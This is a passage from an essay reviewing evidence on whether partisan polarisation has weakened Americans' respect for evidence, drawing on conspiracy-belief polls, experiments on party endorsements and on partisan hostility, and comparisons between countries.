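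Sun's explanation might apply to Congress too. Members who used to read out prepared remarks full of figures may now talk more like ordinary people. Their speeches would then score lower even if they respected evidence as much as before. The timing fits only partly, because evidence-based language in Congress kept becoming more common for 30 years after the war.

### Conspiracy beliefs over time

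Surveys of belief in conspiracy theories are some of the best evidence on whether citizens have become less committed to truth, because pollsters have asked some of the same questions for decades. 59% of Americans say that people are more likely to believe such theories than they were 25 years ago. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, tested this by repeating old poll questions word for word. Of 46 conspiracy theories and related false claims, 7 had gained believers, 17 had lost them and 22 showed no significant change.

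| Belief | First poll | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one man was involved in killing John F. Kennedy | 50% (1966) | 56% |
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% |
| George Soros is secretly plotting to control the world | 19% (2011) | 26% |
| Global warming is a hoax | 37% (2013) | 19% |
| A conspiracy killed Martin Luther King | 59% (1981) | 33% |
| The police conspired to frame O.J. Simpson | 34% (1995) | 11% |

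These comparisons probably exaggerate how many theories have lost support. Pollsters tend to ask about a theory when it is in the news, so the first poll is likely to measure belief near its peak. By 2021 many people would have forgotten the case against O.J. Simpson or never heard of it. Uscinski and colleagues found that newer theories start out with fewer believers than older ones did, which suggests that the public has not become more credulous. One of their questions avoids this timing problem because it is about a theory that researchers invented and that was never in the news, that energy-saving light bulbs make people obedient. The share of people who believed it was 11% in 2011 and 12% in 2021.

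The team also measured general conspiracy thinking, using four statements such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places". In eight surveys between 2012 and 2021, Americans' average agreement rose slightly until 2016, then fell, and by May 2021 was a little lower than in 2012. This is stronger evidence of stability, since the answers don't depend on whether people remember a particular scandal.

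Belief in theories that accuse a party of wrongdoing may depend on who is in power. In March 2020, 27% of Americans agreed that Republicans had stolen the presidential elections of 2000, 2004 and 2016. After a Democrat won the next election, 15% agreed. As with the polls on crime, the change of president probably explains more of this drop than any increase in respect for evidence.

Stable conspiracy beliefs don't prove that commitment to truth is stable, because what people believe also depends on what they hear. People who came to care less about truth might believe no more conspiracy theories than before if they also encountered fewer, though that seems unlikely for the years in question. More likely, the national average conceals opposite changes in the two parties. These surveys also don't test critical thinking, since they don't require anyone to weigh evidence. Most questionnaires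 that measure how much people value evidence date from the 2010s or later, too recently to show how today's Americans compare with those of the 1970s.

### Parties far apart

Experimenters can't polarise a country, so in an experiment published in 2013, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus varied what participants read about the parties. When participants read that the parties were far apart in their positions, their own party's endorsement of a policy influenced them more than strong arguments for the opposing position.

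It is tempting to conclude that polarisation makes people stop caring about good arguments. But an honest voter should also give an endorsement more weight when the parties are far apart, because it then tells her more about whether the policy fits her values. Suppose she starts at even odds that a policy would suit her, and a strong argument against it has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. If the parties mostly agree with each other, her party's endorsement might have a ratio of only 1.5. If they are far apart, it might have a ratio of 6. (The numbers are invented.)

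Parties close together: 1 × 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, a probability of 33%

Parties far apart: 1 × 6 × 1/3 = 2, a probability of 67%

She rejects the policy in the first case and supports it in the second, although she gives the argument its full weight both times. An experimenter would see the endorsement outweigh a strong argument only under polarisation, as in the real experiment. The result shows that polarisation can change which considerations decide people's views, but not that it makes people less interested in the truth.

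### Evidence in a hostile setting

Hostility between the parties' supporters should be easier to separate from honest reasoning, because disliking the other party isn't evidence of whether a particular statistic is right. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, the communication researcher Jin Woo Kim (2025) tested the effect of this hostility using arguments about the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare.

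In a first experiment, in May 2016, 1,514 people recruited on Mechanical Turk read either an unrelated text or a message about the law. The message gave four pieces of evidence either that the law was speeding up the growth of health costs or that it was slowing that growth. Nothing in the experiment was meant to stir up hostility. Democrats and Republicans both shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they read, and on average the messages narrowed the gap in their support for the law by about four points.

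Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence, but it did not make them more biased. This is a little surprising if partisans need ambiguous evidence to argue for their side, as Kunda claimed. People did not forget unwelcome evidence faster either. When Kim questioned them again after about 80 and 160 days, most of the evidence's effect had faded, whichever side it had favoured.

In August 2018, another 4,506 people took part in a second experiment. Before reading anything, some partisans had to write why they were dissatisfied with their own party, while others had to write why they preferred it and disliked the other party. The second task widened the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by 6 or 7 degrees on a 100-degree scale, about half as much as it had grown among Americans over three decades.

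Participants then read about the health law or, in the control groups, about the Greek debt crisis. The messages about the law had polite and rude versions with the same evidence. The rude version in favour of the law, for example, called Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Kim compared people in the calmest setting, who had criticised their own party and read a polite message, with people who had done the hostile writing task, read a rude message, or both. The table shows how far the evidence moved their support for the law in the direction it pointed.

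| Setting | Congenial evidence | Uncongenial evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 points | 6 points |
| Hostile | 7 points | 3 points |

The evidence brought the parties about two points closer together in the calm setting but pushed them about five points further apart in the hostile settings, although everyone had read the same facts. Beliefs about whether the law controlled health costs followed a similar pattern. Kim also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would respond to evidence that went against their views. Participants came close to this standard in the calm setting but not in the hostile ones.

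Unlike most studies of motivated reasoning, this one changed people's feelings by random assignment, so those in the hostile settings did not start with different knowledge or values. The rude messages are the weaker part of the test, because someone who calls her opponents idiots gives readers good reason to doubt that she has chosen her evidence fairly. The writing task avoids this problem, since people in both groups could then read the same polite message. A polite message in favour of the law did not move Republicans who had written about what they disliked in the Democratic Party, but it produced a six-point shift among those who had criticised their own party.

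The writing task may have changed more than feelings. Listing the other party's faults might remind people of good reasons to distrust its claims about health care, and criticising their own party may make them unusually open to the other side. But participants in the first experiment did neither task and responded much like people in the calm setting. It is therefore more likely that hostility made people less open to the other side than that self-criticism made them more open.

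### From one experiment to decades of hostility

A few minutes of writing are unlikely to have changed how much people value truth in general, so Kim's writing task probably raised the value of loyalty, as hostility does in the model of the voter. Kim questioned people only once in the second experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

By 2016, Americans had lived through decades of growing hostility between the parties, yet participants in the first experiment responded to unwelcome evidence about one of the most divisive laws of the time. If long exposure to hostility permanently closed people's minds, they should have resisted that evidence. Hostility seems to matter most at the moment a person encounters evidence. This is not very reassuring, because much political information now reaches people alongside insults.

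Hostility also doesn't appear to affect everything people do with political information. In the experiment by Calianos and colleagues, reducing hostility did not make people less willing to share false headlines. The two results are compatible, because a person can share a story without weighing any evidence for it.

### Comparing countries

If polarisation reduces commitment to truth, that commitment should fall most in countries where the parties have moved furthest apart or grown most hostile. Testing this would require asking the same questions in several countries at several dates. Uscinski and colleagues come closest to this. They polled people in Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden about six conspiracy theories in 2016 and 2018. Of 35 comparisons, one showed a significant increase in belief, seven showed a decrease and 27 showed no clear change. However, the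 polls were only two years apart, and the researchers did not relate the changes to polarisation.

Lasser and colleagues cite a comparison of the news sources that politicians share, in which members of the US Congress, including Democrats, shared less accurate information than members of mainstream parties in Britain and Germany. Conservatives in those two countries did better than American Republicans, so conservatism alone can't explain the Republicans' poor sources. American polarisation might explain them, but so might differences in the news media or in how parties choose their candidates. A comparison of countries at one time can't show whether American politicians were once as careful as British and German ones.

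Some evidence from books points away from polarisation as the cause. Scheffer and colleagues found that fact-related words had become less common since about 2007 in several languages, not only English. If that decline is real, a cause specific to American party politics can't explain all of it.
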